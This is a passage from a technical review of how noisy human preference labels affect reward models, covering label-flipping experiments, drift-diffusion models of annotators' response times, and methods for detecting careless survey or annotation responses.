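A survey analyst can correct an average afterward, but a reward model learns from individual labels, so researchers often measure the damage from wrong labels by flipping some on purpose. Wu did this with the same public Anthropic dataset that supplied the pairs for his swapped-answer experiment. He trained reward models on its 160,800 comparisons after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and tested them on 8,552 others whose labels he left unchanged. At each level, he trained a model with 86 million parameters five times and one with 2 billion parameters three times.

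The table shows how much accuracy the smaller model lost. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of coin flips | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 |

Flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, so the model in the last row was trained on purely random labels. But accuracy fell by less than five points even when 60% of the answers were effectively random.

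The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, fell much faster. Wu estimates that flipping 16% of labels halved the margin for the small model, and flipping 33% halved it for the large one. The earlier calculation predicts roughly this pattern, because random flips shrink utility differences without reversing them, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. The share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with the original labels to almost zero with half the labels flipped, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

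The calculation fits the larger model less well. If a reward model fitted the flipped labels perfectly, its margin would halve at about 15% flips for pairs with a utility difference of 3, and at no more than 25% for very close pairs. The larger model's figure of 33% is above this range. The model went through the data only once, so its scores may not have reached the values given by the formula. The 33% is also not very precise, because it comes from a curve fitted to five levels of corruption.

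The original labels already contained errors, so some labels are wrong even at 0% flips. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their annotators that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong. That may be too low, because the formula for repeat agreement gives about 25% if the researchers and annotators made independent errors at the same rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in this dataset are noisy. Honest disagreement probably accounts for part of each estimate.

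Existing errors make new ones look less harmful. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 10% of all labels at random corrects some of them, and the error rate rises only from 25% to 30%. The test labels contain errors too, which hides part of the damage.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably miss a loss of 0.9 points. Statistical tests can do better, but they require a second model for comparison. Wu compared single models trained on the original labels with single models trained on labels with 10% flipped, and a standard test detected the difference 64% of the time. With 20% flipped, it always did. A developer who has only one dataset, with an unknown error rate, has no cleaner model to compare against.

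As the labels got worse, the models also relied more on the length of an answer. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. With 50% flips, which make the labels pure noise, the scores were too compressed for that measure to show much, but the model still tended to rank answers by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

### Does a smaller margin make the chatbot worse?

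Wu tested how well a damaged reward model chooses answers using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored every choice. When that reward model also made the choices, the average score improved by 0.335 over picking at random. When a reward model trained with half the labels flipped made them, the improvement was about zero.

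The damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This would happen with any reward model, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even if the scores mean nothing. A developer who tracked only these scores would wrongly conclude that the answers were steadily improving.

The experiment favors the original model, because that model's scores were used both to pick the best answers and to grade them. No other model could therefore exceed 0.335 by that measure, and people might not have noticed the same improvement. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what would happen to a chatbot trained on the damaged scores.

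Razin and colleagues give a reason to expect slower training. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher if it gives similar scores to the answers the chatbot is likely to write. What matters is the variance of those scores, and the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

If every score difference halves, the variance falls to a quarter and this minimum time rises by about 59%. Normalising the scores would restore the variance if all the differences had shrunk equally. But it wouldn't restore the large differences, which coin-flip answers compress the most, or remove a growing preference for long answers. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model whose scores varied more could train a chatbot better than a more accurate one.

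### Is it worse to get the close pairs wrong?

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the close pairs almost destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. After the close pairs were flipped, the smaller model ranked the two answers differently from the original model in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were flipped. If annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, those mistakes would be the more damaging kind.

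It is surprising that wrong labels on obvious pairs did so little harm, because they shift the scores much more than wrong labels on close pairs. In a simple reward model with bell-shaped utility differences, flipping the clearest 30% of pairs should reverse what the model learns, while flipping the closest 30% should hardly matter. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to learning, which is true of correct labels but doesn't explain this result.

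An earlier experiment also suggests the opposite. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels made it better. Many of those labels were probably already wrong, so the two experiments may have flipped different kinds of pairs. Wu's selective test is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are the most harmful until someone repeats it on other data.

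### Results from larger models and other kinds of noise

Accuracy also declines slowly in a model four times the size of Wu's larger one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons in which annotators had graded how much better one answer was. They replaced some grades with random ones, like those a careless annotator might give. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the score fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all of them. Randomizing a quarter of the grades is roughly equivalent to flipping one label in eight. The resulting drop of 3.9 points is larger than Wu's at a similar noise level, though on a different test.

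Random labels lowered some scores more than others. With half the labels random, the score on difficult chat questions fell from 72.8% to 63.6%, while the score on safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%. On a second test, RM-Bench, making a quarter of the labels random did not change the average score. Some scores also moved erratically. The reasoning score, for example, was higher with 75% random labels than with 50%, so small differences between conditions probably mean little.

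Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted grades up or down by one level and found almost no loss, even when they shifted every grade. They call this systematic noise, but each grade was equally likely to move in either direction. The test therefore shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise grades, but it doesn't measure the effect of annotators who all err in the same direction.

Two other studies support the view that random noise averages out. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models of several sizes kept most of their accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated Bradley–Terry annotators made 300,000 comparisons, and 33.6% of their labels differed from those of an error-free annotator. The model's performance followed the same scaling trend as with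 perfect labels, although less closely. The paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

Random flips also do limited damage in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that flipping 40% of the labels reduced the trained chatbot's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. These losses of about five points are small, given that the flips left only a fifth of the original signal in the labels.

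Flips that follow a pattern can do far more damage. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated errors that depended on features of each pair, such as answer length, and flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest simulated risk of error. With 40% of labels flipped this way, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing. On a second dataset, where the preferred answers were much easier to recognise, flipping 10% of the labels cut the chatbot's win rate from 87% to 34%.

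The pattern of errors didn't always do the chatbot much harm, though. On the first dataset, its win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4% when 40% of labels were flipped, even though its accuracy almost disappeared. The two DPO studies also used different models and evaluations, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the pattern of errors alone.

Results are similarly mixed for training with answer keys, which uses no comparisons. A language model is rewarded when its final answer to a problem matches the key, but the key may contain errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and accuracy fell measurably even when only 20% to 30% of the answers were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance mostly stayed close to normal with up to 30% of rewards wrong.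 Qwen models tolerated 70% on maths and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. An error rate that is tolerable for one model and subject may therefore be too high for another.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* compared the effects of careless and strategic answers on three models' ranks, using about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. When the researchers made 10% of the votes random, one model rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. When 10% of the votes instead came from people trying to promote one of the three models, the promoted model rose each time. The second model went from 36th to 29th, and the third from 21st to 17th.

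## Why does the time taken to choose reveal how strong a preference is?

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. An analyst can therefore learn something from an annotator's response time that a single click doesn't show, which is how strong the preference is. Using response times helps a lot in theory and in simulations, but it helped only a little in a laboratory experiment with real response times. On a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, real response times were no more useful than random numbers.

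### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, describes how a person reaches a choice over time. The annotator comparing the two answers about candle wax first reads the question and both answers. The model treats this reading as a separate stage, called non-decision time, in which she makes no progress towards a choice.

She then weighs the answers against each other, and the model represents this as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for the left answer pushes the total up and evidence for the right answer pushes it down. After she has been deciding for a time t, the total is

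evidence = d × t + noise

The first part is the drift, which changes the total at a constant rate equal to the utility difference d. The second part is the noise, a series of random steps that are equally likely to go in either direction. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to t. She clicks on the left answer if the total reaches the upper boundary a first, and on the right answer if it reaches −a first. Her response time is the reading time plus the time the total took to reach a boundary.

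If she strongly prefers the left answer, the drift quickly carries the total to the upper boundary, and the noise rarely changes the outcome. If the two answers are nearly equal, the total wanders for longer and may end at either boundary.

The height of the boundary represents how cautious she is. A higher one makes her slower but more consistent. The model gives these formulas for her choice and her average decision time, not counting the reading:

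P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

mean decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If d is 0, the mean decision time is a².

An analyst who ignores the times has only the first formula, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a scale parameter of 2a. Setting a to 1/2 gives the same percentages as in the earlier sections. Papers on response time usually set a to 1, which halves every utility difference, so a 73% chance of choosing the better option corresponds to a difference of 0.5 instead of 1. The rest of this section also sets a to 1, and its unit of time is the average time the annotator needs to decide between two equally good options.

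| Utility difference | Better option chosen | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

These are averages, and individual times vary a lot. At a difference of 1, the mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so a single fast answer is weak evidence of a strong preference.

### Dividing the average choice by the average time

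The utility difference can be recovered from two averages. Code a click on the left as +1 and a click on the right as −1. With the boundary at 1, this code is also the evidence total at the moment she clicks. The total is made up of drift and noise, and the noise averages out to zero, so the average total must equal the drift multiplied by the average time:

mean choice = d × mean decision time

d = mean choice / mean decision time

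At a difference of 1, the annotator chooses the better answer 88.1% of the time, so her mean choice is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. Her mean decision time is also 0.762. Dividing her mean choice by her mean decision time gives 1, which equals the difference.

The argument assumes little more than that the noise averages out. The basic model predicts that right and wrong choices on the same pair take equally long, but in some difficult tasks people's errors are faster than their correct answers. Psychologists account for this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of zero. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) proves that the ratio still works in that case, provided the starting points average zero.

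If the boundary isn't 1, the ratio gives d/a instead of d. Suppose a hastier annotator has the same preference of 1 but a boundary of 0.5. She chooses the better answer 73% of the time and needs 0.23 units on average. The ratio is then 2, twice her real preference. An analyst who used only her choices and assumed a boundary of 1 would get 0.5, half her real preference. The first estimate is too high by the same factor that the second is too low, so the square root of their product gives the correct value of 1. The boundary doesn't affect the ranking of one person's options, because it changes all of that person's estimated utility differences by the same factor.

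### Why time helps most when choices are nearly unanimous

We learn little from choices when almost everyone makes the same one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that asks users whether to buy or skip each product. Most users skip nearly everything, so their choices hardly show which products they dislike and which they almost bought. If a user skips one product at once but hesitates before skipping another, the difference in time suggests that they dislike the first more strongly.

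If 100 people with the same preferences compare two options that differ in utility by 3, there is a 78% chance that all 100 will choose the better one. If the difference is 4, the chance is 97%. We therefore can't tell from a result of 100 to 0 whether the difference is 3 or 4. But we can tell from the average decision time, which is 0.33 for a difference of 3 and 0.25 for a difference of 4, with a standard error below 0.02 for 100 answers.

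The model also implies that, if the analyst knows the boundary, one click with a time gives as much information as 1.8 clicks without one at a difference of 1, about 7 at a difference of 2, and 186 at a difference of 4. At a difference of 0 the time adds nothing, because a small positive difference and an equally small negative one produce the same decision times, and only the choices can show which option is ahead.

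Response times are therefore poorly suited to determining which of two closely matched options a person prefers. They could be more useful for correcting reward models that underestimate large differences, such as the gap between a harmless flaw and a serious mistake.

### Estimators for repeated and unrepeated pairs

Li and colleagues studied a system that picks its own questions and has a fixed amount of the user's time to find the best option. For each pair, their method adds up the choices and divides by the total decision time. It then uses ordinary linear regression to relate these ratios to the features of the options. In simulations on three real-world datasets, the system picked the wrong option less often when it used times as well as choices. Times added little on close pairs but did no harm. The method assumes that the reading portion of each response time is known, although not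 knowing it made a negligible difference in their simulations.

That method needs several answers to each pair. A preference dataset for chatbots usually has only one, so the analyst has to predict the average decision time for each pair from its features. A simple way to use the prediction is to choose the utility differences, r, that minimise the average of

(choice − r × predicted time)²

Any error in the predicted time then carries over to the estimate. If the real difference is 1 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimate is 0.91.

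Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that tolerates such errors. It starts from a rough estimate of the utility difference, which can come from the choices alone, and minimises the average of

(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × rough estimate − r × predicted time)²

Suppose the rough estimate is 1.2 and the predicted time is again 10% too long. The new estimate is 1.02. Its 2% error is roughly the product of the other two errors, 20% and 10%, so it is small whenever both are moderate. The same applies to a moderate mistake about reading time.

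Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when utility is a weighted sum of features, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially as the real utilities get larger, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly. They tested the loss on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. For the Pick-a-Pic test, they used the dataset's images but took the preferences from a scoring model called PickScore and simulated the choices and times with a drift-diffusion model.

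In one artificial test, the boundary varied from 0.5 to 2.5 and was treated as unknown. The mean squared error of the choice-only method rose from 13.1 to 20.2, while that of the new method stayed between 9.3 and 10.1. The effect on decisions was smaller. When the estimates were used to pick the better option in new pairs, the new method lost 14% to 20% less utility through wrong picks than the choice-only method. The simple loss did about equally well at these picks, so the protection against errors mainly improved the estimated sizes of the differences.

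Echenique, Fallah and Jordan avoid predicting decision times altogether. For each answer, with z as the choice and t as the time, their loss is

t × r²/2 − z × r

When one pair has many answers, the total is lowest when r equals the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times, the same ratio as before. For pairs that occur only once, r can be any function of the options' features. The method doesn't require a formula for the whole distribution of times, and it also works with models in which each option gathers evidence separately and the first to gather enough is chosen.

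### A test with real people and sums of money

That paper also used real response times from a 2019 experiment in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The average error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% with choices alone, a difference of about one mistake for every two people. A model that treats each choice as a race between the two options did much worse, at 12.2%.

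Adding response times to the choices also raised the model's estimate of patience for almost 90% of people. Echenique and colleagues consider the new estimates more credible because they predict behaviour better.

The model's predictions of response times fit less well than they appear to. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which the paper presents as accurate, but only about 80% should have if the times followed the drift-diffusion model. People's times evidently varied less than the model predicted, possibly because part of each response time was spent reading, which adds to the average without adding much variation.

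### Anonymous annotators with different tastes

The simple ratio, the overall mean choice divided by the overall mean time, fails when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one by 1, and 30% prefer the long one by 3. On average, people prefer the long answer by 0.2. But the short answer gets 62% of the clicks, so the Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by 0.24. The simple ratio is even further off, putting the short answer ahead by 0.37. It gives more weight to people who take longer, so those with strong preferences count for less because they choose faster.

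Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each answer according to its own response time. They derive the only smooth weighting under which a person's weighted choices average out to that person's utility difference, whatever it is. Averaging over everyone then gives the group's average preference, even if each annotator answers once and nobody records who they are. With the boundary at 1, the weights are as follows:

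| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the example, fast clicks from the 30% would get enough weight to put the long answer ahead. But the result depends heavily on the fastest answers, some of which may be careless. An annotator who knew about the weights could also gain influence by clicking fast.

The method estimates the boundary from the same data and assumes everybody shares it. If some annotators just answer faster than others, their views count for more. An appendix extends the method to account for reading time, provided this time is the same for every answer.

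In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the choice-only method's error stopped shrinking because that method was converging on the wrong value. To test the methods on real data, the researchers pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people from the money experiment, removed the identities, and tried to recover the average of the 98 individual preferences. Each preference had two weights, one for money and one for delay, so it can be drawn as an arrow. With 5,000 choices, the new method's arrow was about 3.6 degrees off target and the choice-only method's was about 6.5 degrees off. Both were close, so the practical gain was modest.

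This experiment also supplied the real data for the 2025 paper, so the two results are not independent evidence that response times help.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

All these estimators treat decision times as measurements, whereas *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only their order. Some annotators are faster than others, so a 20-second answer may be quick for one person and slow for another. The method therefore compares each response time only with others from the same annotator. It can also group comparisons by other things that affect speed, such as text length.

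Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It trains the reward model to predict a larger utility difference for the faster ones, and a positive difference in favour of the chosen answer for all of them. Suppose the group contains one fast and one slow comparison, and the reward model predicts differences of s₁ and s₂ in favour of the chosen answers. Training tries to maximise

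[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)]

If the model predicts 2 for the fast comparison and 1 for the slow one, the expression equals 0.49. If it predicts them the other way round, the expression equals 0.22, so training pushes the model towards the first prediction. When a group contains only one comparison, the expression is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. Only the order of the response times matters, so an annotator who leaves for lunch in the middle of a comparison does little damage, because the break can only make that comparison the slowest in its group.

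Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices, in 100 runs with 50 training comparisons each. They divided the comparisons into five groups with different working speeds. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on the performance measure and how they simulated the choices and times. The table shows the share of new choices that each method predicted correctly after training on all 50 comparisons.

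| Method | Drift-diffusion times | Noisy times from another formula | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no times | 76.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank | 77.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| ResponseRank, all groups ranked together | 69.9% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 67.2% | 67.3% | 69.0% |

The gain was smallest, at 1.4 points, with times from the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three simulations. The loss from using bad times was far larger than the gain from using good ones. Ranking all workers' times together, which confuses fast workers with strong preferences, gave worse results than ignoring the times, and so did using shuffled times, which carry no information.

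### Real response times on chatbot answers

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair has four annotations, drawn from a pool of 227 people, and the dataset records how long each annotation took. They used one randomly chosen annotation per pair to imitate an ordinary dataset. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and by text length, then ranked them two at a time. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and repeated each experiment 30 times.

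For comparison, they also ranked the pairs at random, by whether the annotator had called the preference slight or clear, and by how much the four annotators agreed. The table gives the average scores on RewardBench and its newer version, RewardBench 2.

| What the ranking used | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Random order | 76.3% | 47.7% |
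| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own rating of strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 80.0% | 55.6% |

On RewardBench 2, ranking by response time was about as good as ranking at random, and 5.4 points worse than using no ranking. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, it scored 72.4%, slightly above the standard Bradley–Terry model's 70.9%. But random rankings reached 72.2%, so the times can't explain that improvement. The Bradley–Terry model reached 74.2% when trained for two passes through the data instead of three.

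The ranking method does not seem to be the problem, since with agreement as its signal it matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs. (This wouldn't save a developer money, because measuring agreement took four annotations per pair.) Even the annotators' own ratings of strength improved the score by only 0.6 points, which chance could explain, so a by-product like response time was unlikely to add much here.

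Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were a poor measure of how long annotators took to choose. MultiPref's timer covered the whole task, which included choosing an answer, rating its helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating the strength of the preference and giving reasons. An annotator with a strong preference may have decided quickly and then spent a long time explaining why. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the dataset has no separate time for the choice.

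Even a timer that stopped at the first click would mostly measure reading time. Suppose an annotator needs 20 seconds on average to decide between two equally good answers. By the model's formula, she needs about 10 seconds when the utility difference is 2. But if the second pair is 40 words longer, it takes her another 10 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so the two pairs take about the same total time. Grouping pairs by length helps, but pairs within MultiPref's eight length groups may still have differed by that much.

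Reading and deciding also overlap. If the first answer contains an obvious error in its opening line, a reader may decide before she reaches the second answer. If the error is in the last paragraph, her preference may be just as strong but take several minutes to form. The drift-diffusion model doesn't account for this overlap, because its evidence starts to build up only after the reading is done.

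The positive results come from easier conditions. Simulated times generated by the drift-diffusion model were certain to carry information about preference strength. The real times came from choices between two sums of money, which take only a moment to read. These results support using response times for short, simple options when the timer measures little except the decision. For long chatbot answers, the MultiPref result is more relevant, and it gives developers no reason to train on the total time per task.

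## Can response time tell a careless answer from an easy one?

Response time alone can't tell a careless answer from an easy one. A click after two seconds may come from an annotator who didn't read the answers, or from one who saw at once that the left answer was wrong. Response time works well for finding people who rush through a whole questionnaire, but poorly for finding people who are careless only part of the time. In a laboratory experiment with forced choices, which are fairly similar to pairwise comparisons, careless people took as long as careful ones.

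### Two opposite readings of a fast click

Survey researchers often delete very fast answers because they assume nobody could have read the question in that time. The drift-diffusion model instead treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, and ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, trains a reward model to predict the largest utility differences for the fastest choices. So the answers a survey researcher would delete may influence a reward model the most.

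In the drift-diffusion model, a speed cut-off can also delete many good answers. Suppose an attentive annotator takes 20 seconds on average to decide between two equally good answers, excluding reading time, and a developer deletes every decision that took her less than five seconds. With the boundary at 1, as before, this removes 9% of her decisions at a utility difference of 0, 13% at a difference of 1 and 40% at a difference of 3, so her clearest preferences are deleted most often.

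### From two seconds per question to a statistical model

Researchers usually choose a cut-off by guessing how long an attentive answer must take, or by looking at a graph of the response times. A common guess for questionnaires is two seconds per question. In *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) tried two cut-offs on the answers of 2,847 German students to part of the questionnaire for PISA, an international school study. Raising the cut-off from one second per question to two increased the number of students suspected of careless answering from 64 (2%) to 401 (14%).

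A cut-off works well only if attentive people rarely answer faster than it and careless people usually do. Chatbot answers vary in length, so a fixed number of seconds makes little sense, but a developer could use reading speed instead. An annotator who chooses between two 300-word answers after 20 seconds would have had to read 1,800 words a minute to finish both, so she can't have read them to the end. She may not have needed to, though, if one had an obvious error early on.

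Ulitzsch and colleagues avoid a cut-off by modelling two kinds of behaviour. On each screen of questions, a student is either attentive or careless. Attentive students answer according to their real views, and careless ones choose each option with a fixed probability, whatever the question. The two kinds of answer also have different response times:

log(attentive time) = question's usual time − person's speed − γ × clarity + noise

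log(careless time) = common average + noise

Clarity is how far the person's view lies from the point where they would hesitate, and γ is how much clarity speeds up their answer. The model combines the answers and the times to estimate how likely each student was to be careless on each screen. Attentive and careless times can overlap, but the model assumes that careless answers are no slower on average than attentive ones. It also assumes that nobody switches between answering attentively and carelessly on the same screen.

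The model therefore allows for attentive people answering easy questions quickly. This effect was small in the PISA data. Students took about 4% less time to answer when their view was one standard deviation further from the point of hesitation.

Careless and attentive times overlapped heavily. The model's estimate for a typical careless answer was 2.1 seconds, while the median for all answers was 2.5 seconds. About two thirds of careless answers took between 0.9 and 5.1 seconds. Flagging each answer that took under two seconds would have caught just under half of the careless ones.

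The model classified 6.3% of answers as careless when it had a time for each question. With only the total time per screen, a simpler version gave rates between 8.3% and 13.0%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. In a simulation where the true rate was 5%, the simpler version estimated 9.4%. Developers often have only the total time for a task, so they can expect similar errors. Nobody knows which PISA students were careless, so these data can't show how accurate the model is.

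A similar model for pairwise comparisons would work better if it used the choice as well as the time. Suppose 20% of answers are coin flips that take about two seconds, and the rest come from the attentive annotator above. The table gives the chance that a decision made in under five seconds was a coin flip.

| Utility difference | She chose the better option | She chose the worse option |
|---|---|---|
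| 1 | 53% | 89% |
| 3 | 24% | 99% |

A fast choice is almost certainly careless if the chosen option is much worse than the other, and probably isn't if it is much better. But the developer usually has to estimate the utility difference between the options from the same clicks, as with choices alone.

### Experiments that asked people to be careless

Researchers can measure how well a method detects carelessness only if they know who was careless, and one way to know is to ask some people to answer carelessly. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, did this in five experiments with personality questionnaires. In one experiment, the instructions failed to change people's behaviour. Of the other four, two used Swiss conscripts (357 and 341 people) and two used online workers (481 each). The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer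 carefully, carelessly throughout, or carelessly only in the last third.

The table shows how often each measure ranks a randomly chosen careless set of answers as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The ranges cover the four experiments.

| Measure | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 85–92% | chance to 69% |
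| Consistency across similar questions | 84–93% | 77–86% |
| Trap statements or instructed answers | 76–98% | 62–89% |
| Longest run of identical answers | chance to 70% | chance to 59% |

Response time was one of the best measures for detecting people who were careless throughout. It was one of the weaker ones for people who started carefully and became careless later, partly because averaging their response times dilutes the change. If careless answers take a quarter of the usual time, a person who is careless in the last third of the comparisons finishes only 25% sooner, and careful people differ from one another by that much.

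Two features of the experiments probably made response time look better at detecting carelessness than it is. Goldammer and colleagues told the careless participants to finish as quickly as possible, so their speed is not surprising. In the two online experiments, the researchers also compared each person's careless answers with careful answers the same person had just given to the same questionnaire, and people answer familiar questions faster even when they pay attention. The researchers recommend using average response time only with caution.

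Combining measures worked better. In the first experiment, trap statements such as "I have never used a computer" identified 35% of the partly careless people while wrongly flagging 5% of the careful ones. A combination of all the useful indirect measures, including response time, identified 69% at the same false-positive rate. The researchers seem to have chosen the weights and tested the combination on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy.

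Schroeders and colleagues did test their method on new people, with much worse results. They asked 361 people to answer a web questionnaire normally and 244 to hurry through it without reading carefully. They trained a machine-learning model to tell the two groups apart. Using response times alone, it found 56% of the careless people and wrongly flagged 29% of the attentive ones. When the model also used the answers themselves, it found 60% of the careless people and still wrongly flagged 29% of the attentive ones.

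Those error rates make the model nearly useless when carelessness is rare. If 100 people in 1,000 are careless, it flags 60 of them along with 261 of the 900 attentive people, so 81% of the people it flags are attentive. On simulated data, that figure was only 10% to 26%. Real careless people evidently behave less predictably than simulated ones, so accuracy claims based on simulations deserve some suspicion.

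### A forced-choice experiment where time failed

Kupffer (2025), in *Development and Validation of Indices for Detecting Careless Responding*, tested 11 measures in a laboratory with 430 people. Participants ranked three statements at a time by how well each one described them, 84 times in all. This is closer to a pairwise comparison than rating one statement at a time is, because people have to weigh the statements against each other.

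One group answered normally, and Kupffer asked another to answer like someone who had no interest in the study and had come mainly for the payment or course credit. She excluded the 17% of this second group who could not recall the instructions. The careless group took 19.3 minutes on average and the control group 18.5, a difference that chance could explain. The other ten measures all separated the two groups. For example, careless participants left the statements in the order shown 32% of the time, compared with 21% for the controls. They also reported much less effort and attention.

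There are several possible reasons why response time didn't identify the careless participants. Kupffer suggests that the laboratory setting may have mattered. Her instructions, as she describes them, also stressed indifference rather than speed, unlike those in the other experiments. The careless participants also had to stop and repeat their instructions to an assistant, which may have added to their total time. This interruption can't be the whole explanation, though, because an index based on time per page also hardly differed between the groups.

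In interviews afterwards, the people whom Kupffer had asked to be careless described how they had done it, and they could mention more than one approach. Of these people, 39% said they had answered more quickly, 41% that they had copied the order on the screen, 31% that they had skimmed the statements, 21% that they had read them all and 11% that they hadn't read them. Someone who reads every statement and then ranks at random may not answer quickly.

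Kupffer also tried to distract a third group with ringing phones, pop-up advertisements and an assistant watching a video. Distraction could make careless people slower than careful ones, which would defeat any method that identifies careless answers by their speed. But most participants apparently didn't notice or didn't mind the distractions. She had to exclude 70% of the group, and the remaining 45 people took 18.4 minutes, almost exactly as long as the controls, so the experiment is too small to show how distraction affects response times.

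### Repeated pairs, attention checks and patterns

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had 15 experts on traditional Chinese painting compare pairs of paintings, and repeated some pairs to check their consistency. The experts' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair, and they gave the same answer to repeated pairs between 78% and 93% of the time. The researchers also reviewed the experts whose rankings differed most from the group's.

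They also checked for circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random clicking on the three pairs produces a circle 25% of the time. An attentive annotator who picks the better of two neighbouring paintings 73% of the time, and the better of the two extremes 88% of the time, still produces one 13% of the time. It therefore takes many sets of three to distinguish an attentive annotator from a random clicker.

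Repeating pairs is more efficient if the pairs are fairly clear. An attentive annotator who chooses the better option 88% of the time gives the same answer twice on 79% of pairs, while a random clicker does so on 50%. If a developer repeats 20 such pairs and requires at least 13 matching answers, about 4% of attentive annotators fail and 13% of random clickers pass. The two groups are much harder to separate on close pairs.

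Attention checks need fewer questions. Someone who clicks at random has a 3% chance of passing five checks in which one answer is obviously bad. But someone who reads 80% of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest has a 59% chance of passing all five. The checks can also confuse people who are paying attention. Ulitzsch and colleagues cite a study in which some respondents gave the "wrong" answer to such questions even after reading them aloud.

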